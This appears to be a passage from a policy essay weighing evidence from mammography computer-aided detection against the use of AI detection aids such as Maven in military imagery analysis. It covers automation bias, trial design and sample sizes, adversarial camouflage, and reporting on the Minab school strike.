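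The prompts also helped participants find marked mines much faster than unmarked ones, with about the same accuracy. Army personnel and civilians benefited to a similar extent. Yeh's later dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), again found that prompts drew attention away from unexpected targets, and that the effect depended on how reliable the prompts were.

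Other experiments give partial support. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 college students judged whether each of 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base, contained a camouflaged soldier. Some had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level of accuracy, students over-relied on the aid (27%) more often than they under-relied on it (13%). Over-reliance can mean accepting either a false alarm or a false all-clear, so the 27% does not measure omission errors alone.

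*Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust* (2024) describes an experiment in which people counted sea creatures in images where software had drawn boxes. When the researchers removed half the boxes, people counted less accurately but spent about as long on each image as when every creature had a box, so they apparently did not search longer to make up for the missing boxes. The experiment compares a poor aid with a perfect one, so it does not show that people would have done better with no boxes.

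Graybeal, an Army psychologist, tested soldiers with no prompts, perfect prompts and prompts that pointed slightly to one side of the threat. Prompts helped the soldiers substantially, but soldiers performed worse with imprecise prompts than with perfect ones. Even the imprecise prompts pointed roughly towards a threat, so this result does not rule out harm from missing prompts.

These experiments make it likely that wrong or missing prompts can lead people to miss military targets, but none of them tested professional imagery analysts. The participants were mostly students, volunteers and soldiers.

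### Experts and military training

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly, or gave experts a task outside their normal work. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that matched their job.

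Mammography is an exception to that pattern. The readers in Taplin's experiment were radiologists doing a task close to their normal work, yet their detection rate for cancers that CAD left unmarked was seven percentage points lower when they used CAD than when they didn't. Expertise may reduce the effect in analysts, as experience did in Dratsch's radiologists, but it would be rash to assume that expertise eliminates it.

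The best recent evidence from future military officers concerns how they respond to advice rather than how they search images. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They could then change their answer after receiving advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst. The cadets did so in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%.

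The researchers conclude that cadets have better calibrated trust in algorithms than the public. But the cadets were much more accurate in the practice rounds (77% against 52%), and people who are better at a task have less reason to change their answers. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had more experience of AI.

Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, so the experiment could not detect someone looking less carefully because they expected advice. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) describes a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues that suggests this order matters. Prompts had little effect on radiologists who had already interpreted the image, but when the prompts appeared with the image, radiologists found fewer of the unmarked targets. If Maven's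 boxes are on the screen from the start, analysts are in the second, riskier situation.

### How similar the search is

People searching overhead images struggle with clutter and partial concealment, as mammogram readers do. Without boxes, the volunteers looking for Scud launchers found 95% on open ground but only 63% among scattered trees. *Psych-Occlusion* (2024) tested people looking for a person in drone images and found that they did worse as more vegetation or other cover hid the person and as the distance grew.

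The rarity of targets also seems to matter. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) reports an experiment in which people outlined small solar panels in aerial images. They missed panels more often than they marked other things as panels, and they did worse where panels were scarce. Previous experience made no significant difference. In both this task and mammography, people searching mostly empty images miss more of what is there, although scarcity means fewer panels per unit of area in the first and fewer women with cancer in the second.

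These parallels concern visual search, so they support carrying over findings about where people look and when they stop looking. They give much less support for carrying over findings about judgement, such as how a missing prompt affects a radiologist's view of an ambiguous shadow, because an analyst may decide that a shape is a launcher on quite different grounds.

### Targets that both the software and the analyst miss

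Object-detection software has trouble with poor light, motion blur, unusual angles, and objects that are small, distant, partly hidden or camouflaged, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). Most of these conditions also make detection harder for people, so analysts and their software probably miss many of the same objects, as mammogram readers and CAD missed many of the same cancers.

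Analysts and detection software will not miss all the same targets. On open ground, the program used by See and colleagues failed to mark launchers that the volunteers then found every time. That program mainly picked out unusually bright patches of radar return, so a modern neural network would fail on different images. But *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* also notes that some of the things AI finds difficult are not intuitive to humans, even though people can often predict its mistakes.

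A missing prompt can do more harm when the aid misses targets that analysts would have found alone. Suppose the absence of a box leads analysts to pass over one in five of the targets they would otherwise have reported. If they would have found 95% of the unmarked targets alone, their sensitivity on those targets falls by 19 percentage points. If they would have found only 20%, it falls by four. An aid that misses the same targets as its users therefore offers them little protection but cannot mislead them much. An aid that misses easy targets could offer more protection overall, but each miss is more likely to make an analyst overlook a target they would have found.

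If analysts and the software fail on the same targets, that is therefore a reason to expect limited help from the software rather than harm. To estimate how often these failures overlap, researchers would need analysts' unaided decisions and the software's output on the same targets. The British trial provided comparable data for mammography.

### Learning when the software fails

If people can often predict an AI's mistakes, analysts might learn to search harder where the software is weak, but experiments on reliance are less encouraging. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites work by Maltz and Shinar and others on unreliable aids. People depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but once it is right less than about 75% of the time, they may keep using it even though they would do better to ignore it.

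The volunteers in the Scud experiment seem to have had some sense that the boxes were wrong. Their confidence was 4.7 on a six-point scale when the boxes included the launcher and 3.9 when the boxes marked only background, about the same as with no boxes. They also took longer to find the launcher when every box was wrong, an average of 8.3 seconds, against 5.5 without boxes. However, they knew that each image contained a launcher, so they could tell from four unconvincing boxes that the program had failed. An analyst looking at an unmarked stretch of desert cannot tell this from the lack of boxes, because there is usually nothing there to mark.

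Information about an aid's general quality does not solve this problem. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was sensible given what the cadets knew. But the researchers had varied the description independently of whether the advice was right, so it could not help a cadet recognise a wrong answer. Accrediting a model for use at NGA might similarly raise analysts' trust in it without helping them notice a particular failure.

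A different display might help. Kneusel and Mozer replaced boxes with shading that became stronger as the software's confidence increased, and they report that shading worked better than boxes on natural images. In their first experiment, 25 people recruited online searched a grid of 100 handwritten digits for ten 2s. Even shading from a very weak classifier (*d′* of 0.75) seemed to help. Halfway through the time allowed, people had found 54% of the 2s with the shading and 49% without it, although the researchers warn that they tried several comparisons before reporting this one.

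Shading still gives some emphasis to a target that scores just below the threshold for a box. But it also makes low-scoring items fainter, so a launcher that the software badly misjudged could become harder to see than on the original image, whereas a missing box would not make it fainter.

Together, the four premises make some harm from missing prompts likely, particularly when boxes appear with the image and analysts have to move on quickly, but they do not establish how large it would be. In mammography, estimates from comparing readers with and without an aid range from about five percentage points on unmarked features in the British trial to 32 points in the recent eye-tracking experiment. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for an agency's own analysts.

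### A trial for imagery analysts

The case for testing depends far less on how similar the two tasks are. CAD succeeded in early tests but not in clinics, and the tests of the software had not measured what readers did with its marks. The same can happen wherever software advises a person who then decides, whatever the images show. An agency therefore needs to test its analysts working with the aid, even if their work resembles mammography in no other way.

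A first trial could follow the design of the British one. Each analyst would examine the same images with and without the aid, in random order, with several weeks between the two readings. See and colleagues showed both versions in one session of about 90 minutes, so some volunteers may have remembered where the launchers were. The analysts should already have used the aid in their normal work long enough to form habits, and the trial should display the boxes the same way. A third condition, in which the boxes appear only after the analyst has recorded an initial answer, would show whether a read-first rule is worth the extra time.

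The set must include many images on which the aid fails, and adding analysts cannot make up for a shortage of them. Suppose the aid's effect on detection varies from one unmarked target to another with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With nine unmarked targets, as in the City group's set, the 95% margin of error on the average effect is about 13 points either way, however many people read them. With 60, it is about five points, before allowing for differences between analysts.

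The failures in the test should be ones the aid makes in real use. Deleting boxes from easy targets would test failures that might never occur. If the aid misses 10% of targets, a natural sample would need 600 targets to include 60 failures, so the researchers would have to select extra failures. Analysts who noticed them might stop trusting the aid. One remedy is to give two groups of analysts sets with different shares of failures and compare how far each group relies on the boxes.

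Many of the images should contain no target, and some of these should have false boxes while the rest have no boxes. Researchers could use the false reports on these images to determine whether the aid had made analysts less willing to report targets or worse at distinguishing them from background. The researchers should also record how long each search took, since speed is the main advantage NGA claims for Maven.

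They would then divide the results in three ways:

- By what the aid did: it marked the target, marked only something else, or marked nothing.
- By difficulty, measured as the share of other analysts who missed the target without the aid.
- By analyst, using a separate set of unaided readings to measure each person's ability.

The separate readings would guard against regression to the mean, the main weakness of the 2013 analysis of the British trial. The researchers should set the dividing lines before they see any results.

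Recruiting analysts for a study need not be an obstacle. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested whether intelligence analysts could tell real images from AI-generated ones. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences in North Carolina arranged the session, and the Defense Department provided some of the funding.

After the laboratory trial, the agency would need to study analysts doing their real work, because people search differently when targets are rare and the work is urgent. It could randomly assign incoming images to be read with or without boxes, much as the Swedish trial assigned women to screening with or without AI. Analysts who had not seen the boxes would then re-examine a random sample from both groups, including images in which nobody had reported anything. Two people can miss the same target, so these checks would undercount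 misses, but would do so in both groups.

### How many targets a trial needs

A follow-up in real use has to be very large if targets are rare. Suppose that analysts find 85% of targets under one arrangement and 90% under the other. If different images go to each group, the number of real targets needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities. The value 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 0.85 and 0.90, the formula gives

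7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 680 targets.

If five images in every thousand contain a target, about the rate of cancer in screening, each group needs about 136,000 images.

Those numbers are for a difference across all targets. To detect omission errors, the researchers have to compare unmarked targets alone. The next table assumes that the aid misses 10% of targets and uses the drops in sensitivity measured in Taplin's experiment and the recent eye-tracking experiment for cancers the aid missed.

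| Sensitivities to tell apart | Unmarked targets per group | All targets per group | Images per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 90%, all targets | – | 680 | 136,000 |
| 37% and 30%, unmarked targets | 710 | 7,100 | 1.4 million |
| 71% and 39%, unmarked targets | 34 | 340 | 68,000 |

A very large effect would be detectable with fewer images than there were women in the Swedish trial, but a seven-point effect could go unnoticed in a million images. Averaging across marked and unmarked targets would make it even harder to see. An agency that looked only at its overall detection rate could therefore use an aid for years without discovering that the aid was causing omission errors.

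A laboratory trial is much smaller because the researchers choose the images and each analyst serves as their own comparison. In the British trial, readers changed their decision about a cancer 14% of the time. If analysts changed theirs as often, about 440 targets, each read twice by one analyst, would be enough to tell 85% from 90%. Having several analysts read each target reduces the number of targets needed, but not in proportion, because twenty analysts looking at the same well-hidden launcher provide less information than twenty looking at different ones.

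The rate of five per thousand is also only an example. Aircraft at a busy airfield appear in nearly every image, so an agency could test its analysts on them with a few hundred images. The result might not apply to mobile launchers, which are rarer and harder to see, so the agency would need a separate test for them.

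## Where the comparison with imagery intelligence fails

People search overhead images much as they search mammograms, but under different conditions. A human reads every screening mammogram, tumours do not change their appearance to avoid software, and cancer registries later reveal many of the readers' mistakes. None of these conditions is guaranteed in imagery analysis. Some of the differences make the mammography record too pessimistic a guide to computer aids for imagery analysis, and others make it too optimistic. The record provides no evidence on a few other questions.

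### Images that nobody reads

Mammography studies compare an aid with a person who would have read the image anyway. Even the Swedish MASAI trial, which used triage, used the aid's score only to decide whether one radiologist or two would read an examination. An aid can add fairly little in this setting because trained readers already find most cancers.

Satellites produce far more images than analysts can open. Federal News Network quotes Robert Cardillo, NGA's former director, as saying that in his time an image was either looked at by a person or filed in the library unexamined. According to the same article, Planet Labs alone was taking 1.5 million pictures a day, and NGA had calculated that it would need six million analysts to keep up. Defense Daily reports that under one purchasing programme, satellite companies supplied 50,000 raw images a week and NGA's analysts used 10,000 of them.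 Many of the rest may have shown cloud or empty sea, so analysts did not necessarily miss four-fifths of what mattered.

Suppose that analysts can view 10% of the images that arrive, and that they find 80% of the targets in those images. If targets are spread evenly, the analysts find

0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of all targets.

Now suppose that a detector screens every image and marks 60% of the targets, and that analysts confirm 90% of the targets it marks. Together they find

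0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of all targets.

This hypothetical detector misses 40% of targets, more than CAD missed in the British trial, yet analysts find almost seven times as many targets with it as without it. Automation bias could hardly reverse that advantage, which would disappear only if analysts confirmed as few as about 13% of the marked targets. Mammography is therefore much too pessimistic a precedent for images that would otherwise go unread.

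The size of the gain depends on two assumptions. One is that targets are spread evenly, but analysts look where they expect to find something. Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, estimated that analysts may spend up to half their time on familiar activity in places everybody is already watching (Lopez, *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*). If the 10% of images that analysts choose contain half of all the targets, analysts find 40% of all targets without the detector, and its advantage shrinks to 14 percentage points. If those images contain more than 67.5% of the targets, analysts who gave up their own search to check the detector's marks would find fewer targets than before.

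The other assumption is that analysts have time to check every mark. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA receives millions of detections a day. Suppose a million images arrive, 5,000 contain a target, and analysts can open 100,000. If a detector marks 3,000 of the targets and 2% of the empty images, analysts have about 22,900 images to check and can open them all with time to spare. If it marks 20% of the empty images, they have about 202,000 to check and can open only half. They would then find about 27% of the targets, still more than three times as many as without the detector.

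Analysts may never see the 40% of targets that the detector leaves unmarked. Without the detector, they would have found 8% of those, or about 3% of all targets, so the new arrangement loses some targets but gains many more. In the version with few false marks, analysts could use their spare time to open about 77,000 unmarked images at random. They would find only another 2.5% of all targets, but they could also estimate how many the detector is missing.

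Shelby Pierson, another former director for analysis at NGA, goes further in *Sensing the Threat* (2026), proposing that a machine make the first pass over all imagery by default and that analysts have to justify scanning by hand. Pierson cites radiology as a parallel, arguing that its most effective uses of AI have the machine detect first and the clinician judge afterwards. Screening mammography supports only part of this. Radiologists read every examination in both MASAI and the German PRAIM study, so neither can show what happens when nobody opens the images the software does not flag. The number of images that go unread is a better argument for Pierson's proposal than the example of radiology.

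### Opponents who adapt

Mammography software can lose accuracy when a clinic buys a new X-ray machine, but nobody tries to make it fail, as military opponents do with software that analyzes intelligence imagery. Pierson warns that opponents modify their equipment and use camouflage and deception, so a model trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete. Secrecy rules often make this worse by keeping developers from the images they need to retrain the model.

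Computer-vision researchers have repeatedly fooled detection software, including software trained on aerial images, by altering how objects look. Fooling a known program in a test is easier than fooling an unknown one in a war, so these results do not show how often an army could do it. But they mean an agency cannot treat its detector's error rate as a fixed property of the software.

A second invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that analysts find 80% of targets unaided. With an aid, they find 90% of the targets it marks and 50% of those it leaves unmarked. If the aid misses a share *m* of all targets, analysts using it find

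0.90 × (1 − *m*) + 0.50 × *m* = 0.90 − 0.40*m*.

The result is above 80% only while *m* is below 25%.

| Share of targets the aid misses | Targets analysts find with the aid | Difference from 80% unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | +6 points |
| 25% | 80% | 0 |
| 40% | 74% | −6 points |
| 60% | 66% | −14 points |

The earlier calculation for the British trial took the same form, but a screening programme can estimate *m* from last year's cancers and expect this year's to be similar. An opponent can deliberately raise *m*. Suppose the aid misses 10% of launchers in the open and 70% of those under a new kind of cover. Once the opponent has covered a quarter of its launchers, *m* reaches 25% and the aid no longer helps. An agency that had tested the aid only on launchers in the open would still believe that it missed 10%.

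If an opponent could make a detection aid miss its equipment, the analysts using the aid would be in the same position as the readers in the City University experiment, whose familiar aid had become much less sensitive without their knowledge. Unlike the City researchers, who picked the aid's failures for a study, an opponent would pick the ones that hid its most valuable equipment.

Good camouflage also fools people, which limits how much of the loss the aid can cause. If unaided analysts would have found only 60% of the unmarked targets, the aid lowers their detection rate on those targets by ten percentage points instead of 30, and it raises the average detection rate as long as it misses fewer than half of all targets. Analysts still find fewer targets than they did before the opponent hid them. The aid does the most harm when a disguise hides a target from the software but would not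 have hidden it from an unaided analyst.

Decoys cause false positives. CAD's false marks fell on tissue that looked suspicious by accident, whereas people build decoys to look like real targets. Suppose an opponent has 10 launchers and 40 decoys, the detector marks all 50, and analysts accept 90% of the launchers and 20% of the decoys. The analysts report nine launchers and eight decoys, so nearly half of their reports are wrong.

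Before deep learning arrived, two Air Force officers, Folker and Bressette (2012), warned in *Realizing the Potential of Analytics* that programs designed to find only signatures already observed could hide a change in enemy tactics. They also pointed out that a cyberattack on the automated system might go unnoticed.

An agency can respond by retraining its software. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER that lets troops train a model for a particular need in hours or days instead of months. If they can do this faster than an opponent can change its equipment, *m* may stay low. Hiding a launcher also takes the opponent time and materials, and armies were deceiving human photo interpreters long before detection software existed. However, Pierson reports that the usual approval process freezes a model in its approved form. But if the model were updated often, analysts could not learn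 from experience when to trust it. On balance, the mammography record is too optimistic a guide here, since no clinic has had to use CAD against an opponent.

### Changing targets, sensors and terrain

A screening mammogram shows one organ in standard views, and CAD looked for only a few kinds of sign. Imagery analysts look for many kinds of object, in deserts, forests and cities, with several types of sensor. Pierson recalls that automatic target recognition in the 1980s and 1990s was sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, and writes that users must now validate a model's output for targeting across sensors, conditions and time. The level of detail needed also varies. An analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, while someone choosing targets may have to tell a T-72 from a T-90, a later Russian model.

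The miss rate of an aid for such work varies with the terrain. If the aid misses 10% of targets in the desert and 40% in forest, then on the figures in the table above it raises analysts' detection rate by six percentage points in the desert and lowers it by six in forest. An agency that tested it in the desert could therefore wrongly expect it to help in forest. Analysts' unaided performance would also change with the terrain, as it did among the trees in the Scud experiment, so the agency would have to measure both that and the aid's miss rate again.

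NGA also wants software to find things nobody has specified in advance. Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) reports that the next stage of Maven is meant to spot "anomalies" as well as known objects. CAD never had this task, since it marked places that might show cancer, and a biopsy could settle whether they did. A mark that means only "this is unusual" has no such test, and mammography offers no evidence about how readily people accept or dismiss one. Analysts might also take the absence of an anomaly alert as a sign that nothing is happening, which would be much broader reassurance than a mammogram without prompts can give.

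Even so, wrong or missing prompts seem to have had similar effects in the experiments on mammograms and on radar images. The direction of the effect may therefore carry over to new targets and sensors even though its size does not.

### Judgements that nobody checks

Further tests usually show within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, and registries reveal many missed cancers within a year or two. Without these records, researchers could not have discovered how little CAD helped in American clinics. Even with them, the study by Lehman and colleagues came 17 years after the FDA approved the first product.

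Nobody keeps an equivalent registry of launchers that analysts have overlooked. Arthur and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field still needed to build an "evaluation infrastructure" to measure each part of the work and the quality of the decisions that people and machines make together.

Analysts do get some feedback. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a user of the platform can order a strike and then monitor its effects on surveillance feeds. But like biopsies without a cancer registry, this feedback covers only the cases that were reported, not those that were missed. Suppose that analysts report 100 targets and 80 prove to be real. If they missed ten others, their sensitivity was 89%. If they missed a thousand, it was 7%, but the feedback on their 100 reports would be the same. Video of a strike may also show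 that a building is gone without showing who was using it.

Agencies may therefore fall back on what they can measure. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth called the ability to tell combatants from non-combatants vital. He then said the best way to judge the year was by how quickly the agency ran its models and reached a conclusion. Anyone can time a model without ground truth, but a faster model may be no more accurate.

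Feedback can also exist without reaching the people who need it. On 28 February 2026, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 123 children, according to a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's inquiry, relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The building had once belonged to a military base. At some point between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances and a painted sports field appeared. An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Officials reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the database.

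These reports describe an outdated record, not a detector that failed to mark something, so Minab is not evidence about missing prompts. The analyst saw what had changed, but a wrong entry in a target database can stand until somebody has a reason to check it. Mammography differs because a screening programme takes new images of each woman every year or every few years, and a reader examines them.

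Analysts have some advantages over mammogram readers. They can look at the same place again within days, and a launcher hidden on Monday may be in the open on Thursday. An agency can also create its own ground truth by putting equipment in a known location, as the Air Force did when it parked a Scud launcher in Florida. Hospitals cannot do this with tumours. Such tests require the right equipment, though, and they measure only how well analysts find launchers hidden for an exercise, which is different from finding those an enemy has hidden in wartime.

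The lack of routine feedback in imagery intelligence makes harm from a detection aid harder to notice, though it does not by itself increase that harm. Anyone relying on the mammography record would therefore overestimate how easily such harm can be noticed.

### The cost of a miss and of a false report

In screening, a miss delays a cancer diagnosis, and a false alarm usually leads to further tests and some weeks of worry. Programmes disagree about how to balance these harms, but the balance is roughly the same for each woman, whereas in imagery analysis it depends on what the report is for.

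If a correct report has no cost and a correct "nothing there" has none either, an analyst should report a possible target when its probability exceeds

cost of a false report / (cost of a false report + cost of a miss).

Suppose an analyst sees a shed that may hold a missile about to be fired, and a drone could be sent for another look. If missing a missile would be 49 times as bad as wasting a flight, the analyst should report any shed with more than a 2% chance of holding one. But if the decision is whether to strike the shed, and hitting civilians would be nine times as bad as letting a missile go, the chance has to be above 90%.

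NGA does both warning and targeting. The director told Defense One that the threats that kept him awake were those he or his analysts might miss, which is a worry about warning. Pierson writes that in targeting, law, ethics and escalation matter most, and that officials tend to fall back on human review.

The same effect of an aid can therefore be good in one job and bad in the other. If analysts became as cautious as the City group's readers, they could miss preparations for an attack, but they could also spare a building full of civilians. The extra recalls in Fenton's 2007 study led mostly to unnecessary tests, but in a targeting cell the equivalent would be extra strikes. Evidence from mammography can help predict how an aid changes the two kinds of error, but it cannot determine how many false reports an agency should accept to avoid one miss.

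Mammography and imagery intelligence are most alike when a report leads only to another look. Pierson describes an automated system that monitored a container ship after the ship showed signs of suspicious activity. This is much like recalling a patient for further tests, because more evidence is collected before anyone does something irreversible.

### Time limits

Whitworth said Army leaders want a unit to be able to make a thousand high-quality decisions in an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target, which is one decision every 3.6 seconds. He also described a 20-person targeting cell that had used Maven to match a cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. If 20 people divided the thousand decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

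Radiologists in the German study typically spent 30 seconds or less on a screening examination, so 72 seconds is not short by comparison. But the radiologists were answering one question about a standard set of images, whereas a person choosing a target also has to consider who else is nearby, how old the intelligence is and whether the law permits a strike. Seconds alone are therefore a poor measure of time pressure.

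The effect of such pressure on automation bias is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues write that time constraints, workload, task difficulty and stress can worsen or reduce the bias, but they treat the question as outside the scope of their paper. No study of mammography has tested readers under anything like wartime deadlines. People in a hurry would probably rely on the software more, which would make the mammography record too optimistic a guide to imagery intelligence, but this is a guess.

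Software could also relieve the pressure by taking over routine searches, as Kalweit hoped. Whether it does depends largely on what managers do with the time saved. If NGA's analysts worked the same hours while sorting through the 40% more imagery that Defense Daily reported, their average time per image fell by about 29%. The published figure doesn't show whether they skimmed everything faster or dismissed empty images quickly and studied the rest with more care.

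The reports on Minab suggest what can happen when time is short. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also relies on Bloomberg's account, reports that staff in earlier conflicts could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but did much of this work in minutes with Maven before the attack on Iran. The order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time available, so the software was not the only source of haste.

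Accounts differ on how people used the software's warnings, or the lack of them. Bloomberg's sources said some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they took the absence of a warning as reassurance, much as a reader might with an unmarked mammogram. Palantir, Maven's maker, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. By contrast, CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if they concern different systems or different staff.

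All of this comes from anonymous officials. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and AI's role remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself.

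### Confirmation by a second analyst or another source

An analyst's reading of an image is seldom final. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) describes intelligence analysts writing formal reports with colleagues, listing the information behind them, and revising and defending them when others object. Imagery analysts can also draw on other kinds of intelligence, as Arthur and colleagues stress. A single American mammogram reader has much less outside help, so European double reading is a closer comparison, and CAD's record in American clinics may understate how well computer aids would work in imagery analysis.

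The protection depends on whether the second opinion is independent. The next table extends the break-even example to two analysts. It assumes that a target counts as found if either analyst reports it and that their errors are independent within each column. The last column assumes that the aid misses 40% of targets.

| Who examines the image | Marked targets found | Unmarked targets found | All targets found |
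|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst, no aid | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| One analyst with the aid | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Two analysts, no aid | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Two analysts, both with the aid | 99% | 75% | 89% |
| Two analysts, one with the aid | 98% | 90% | 95% |

A second analyst finds many of the targets that the first one missed. But when both use the aid, their detection rate is still about seven percentage points lower than that of two unaided analysts. The aid has less to add with two analysts, so it now helps only if it misses less than 12.5% of targets. If one of the two works without the aid, nearly all of the loss disappears.

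Real analysts would do worse than the table suggests, because people tend to miss the same difficult targets. In the worst case, two analysts who both treat unmarked areas as clear could miss exactly the same targets, so the second would add nothing. The calculation also covers only misses. Allowing either analyst to report a target increases false reports, while requiring both to agree would reduce false reports but increase misses.

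Several people had reviewed the school at Minab, but repeated review gives little protection when each reviewer starts from the same record. According to Just Security, officers reportedly drew up the coordinates from the old military classification without checking it against current imagery, although the school was recognisable in public satellite images. A team that maps civilian surroundings might have checked the site independently, but Zee News reports that the Pentagon had cut the staff of such teams and that none of their members reviewed the site.

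NGA's label for machine-generated products may help readers judge whether two reports are independent. Whitworth told a conference that commanders need to know when a machine has produced a report so that they can "possibly ask additional questions", according to Breaking Defense. They could usefully ask whether a second report came from the same detector, because two reports based on one model's output do not independently confirm a finding.

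Other kinds of intelligence can provide a more independent check than a second look at the same picture. For example, netting over a launcher does not hide its crew's radio traffic. But an opponent who hides the launcher may also order the crew to keep radio silence, and then both sources miss it. The sources can also falsely agree, because an analyst who has already seen a box on the screen may read more into an ambiguous radio intercept and take it as confirmation.
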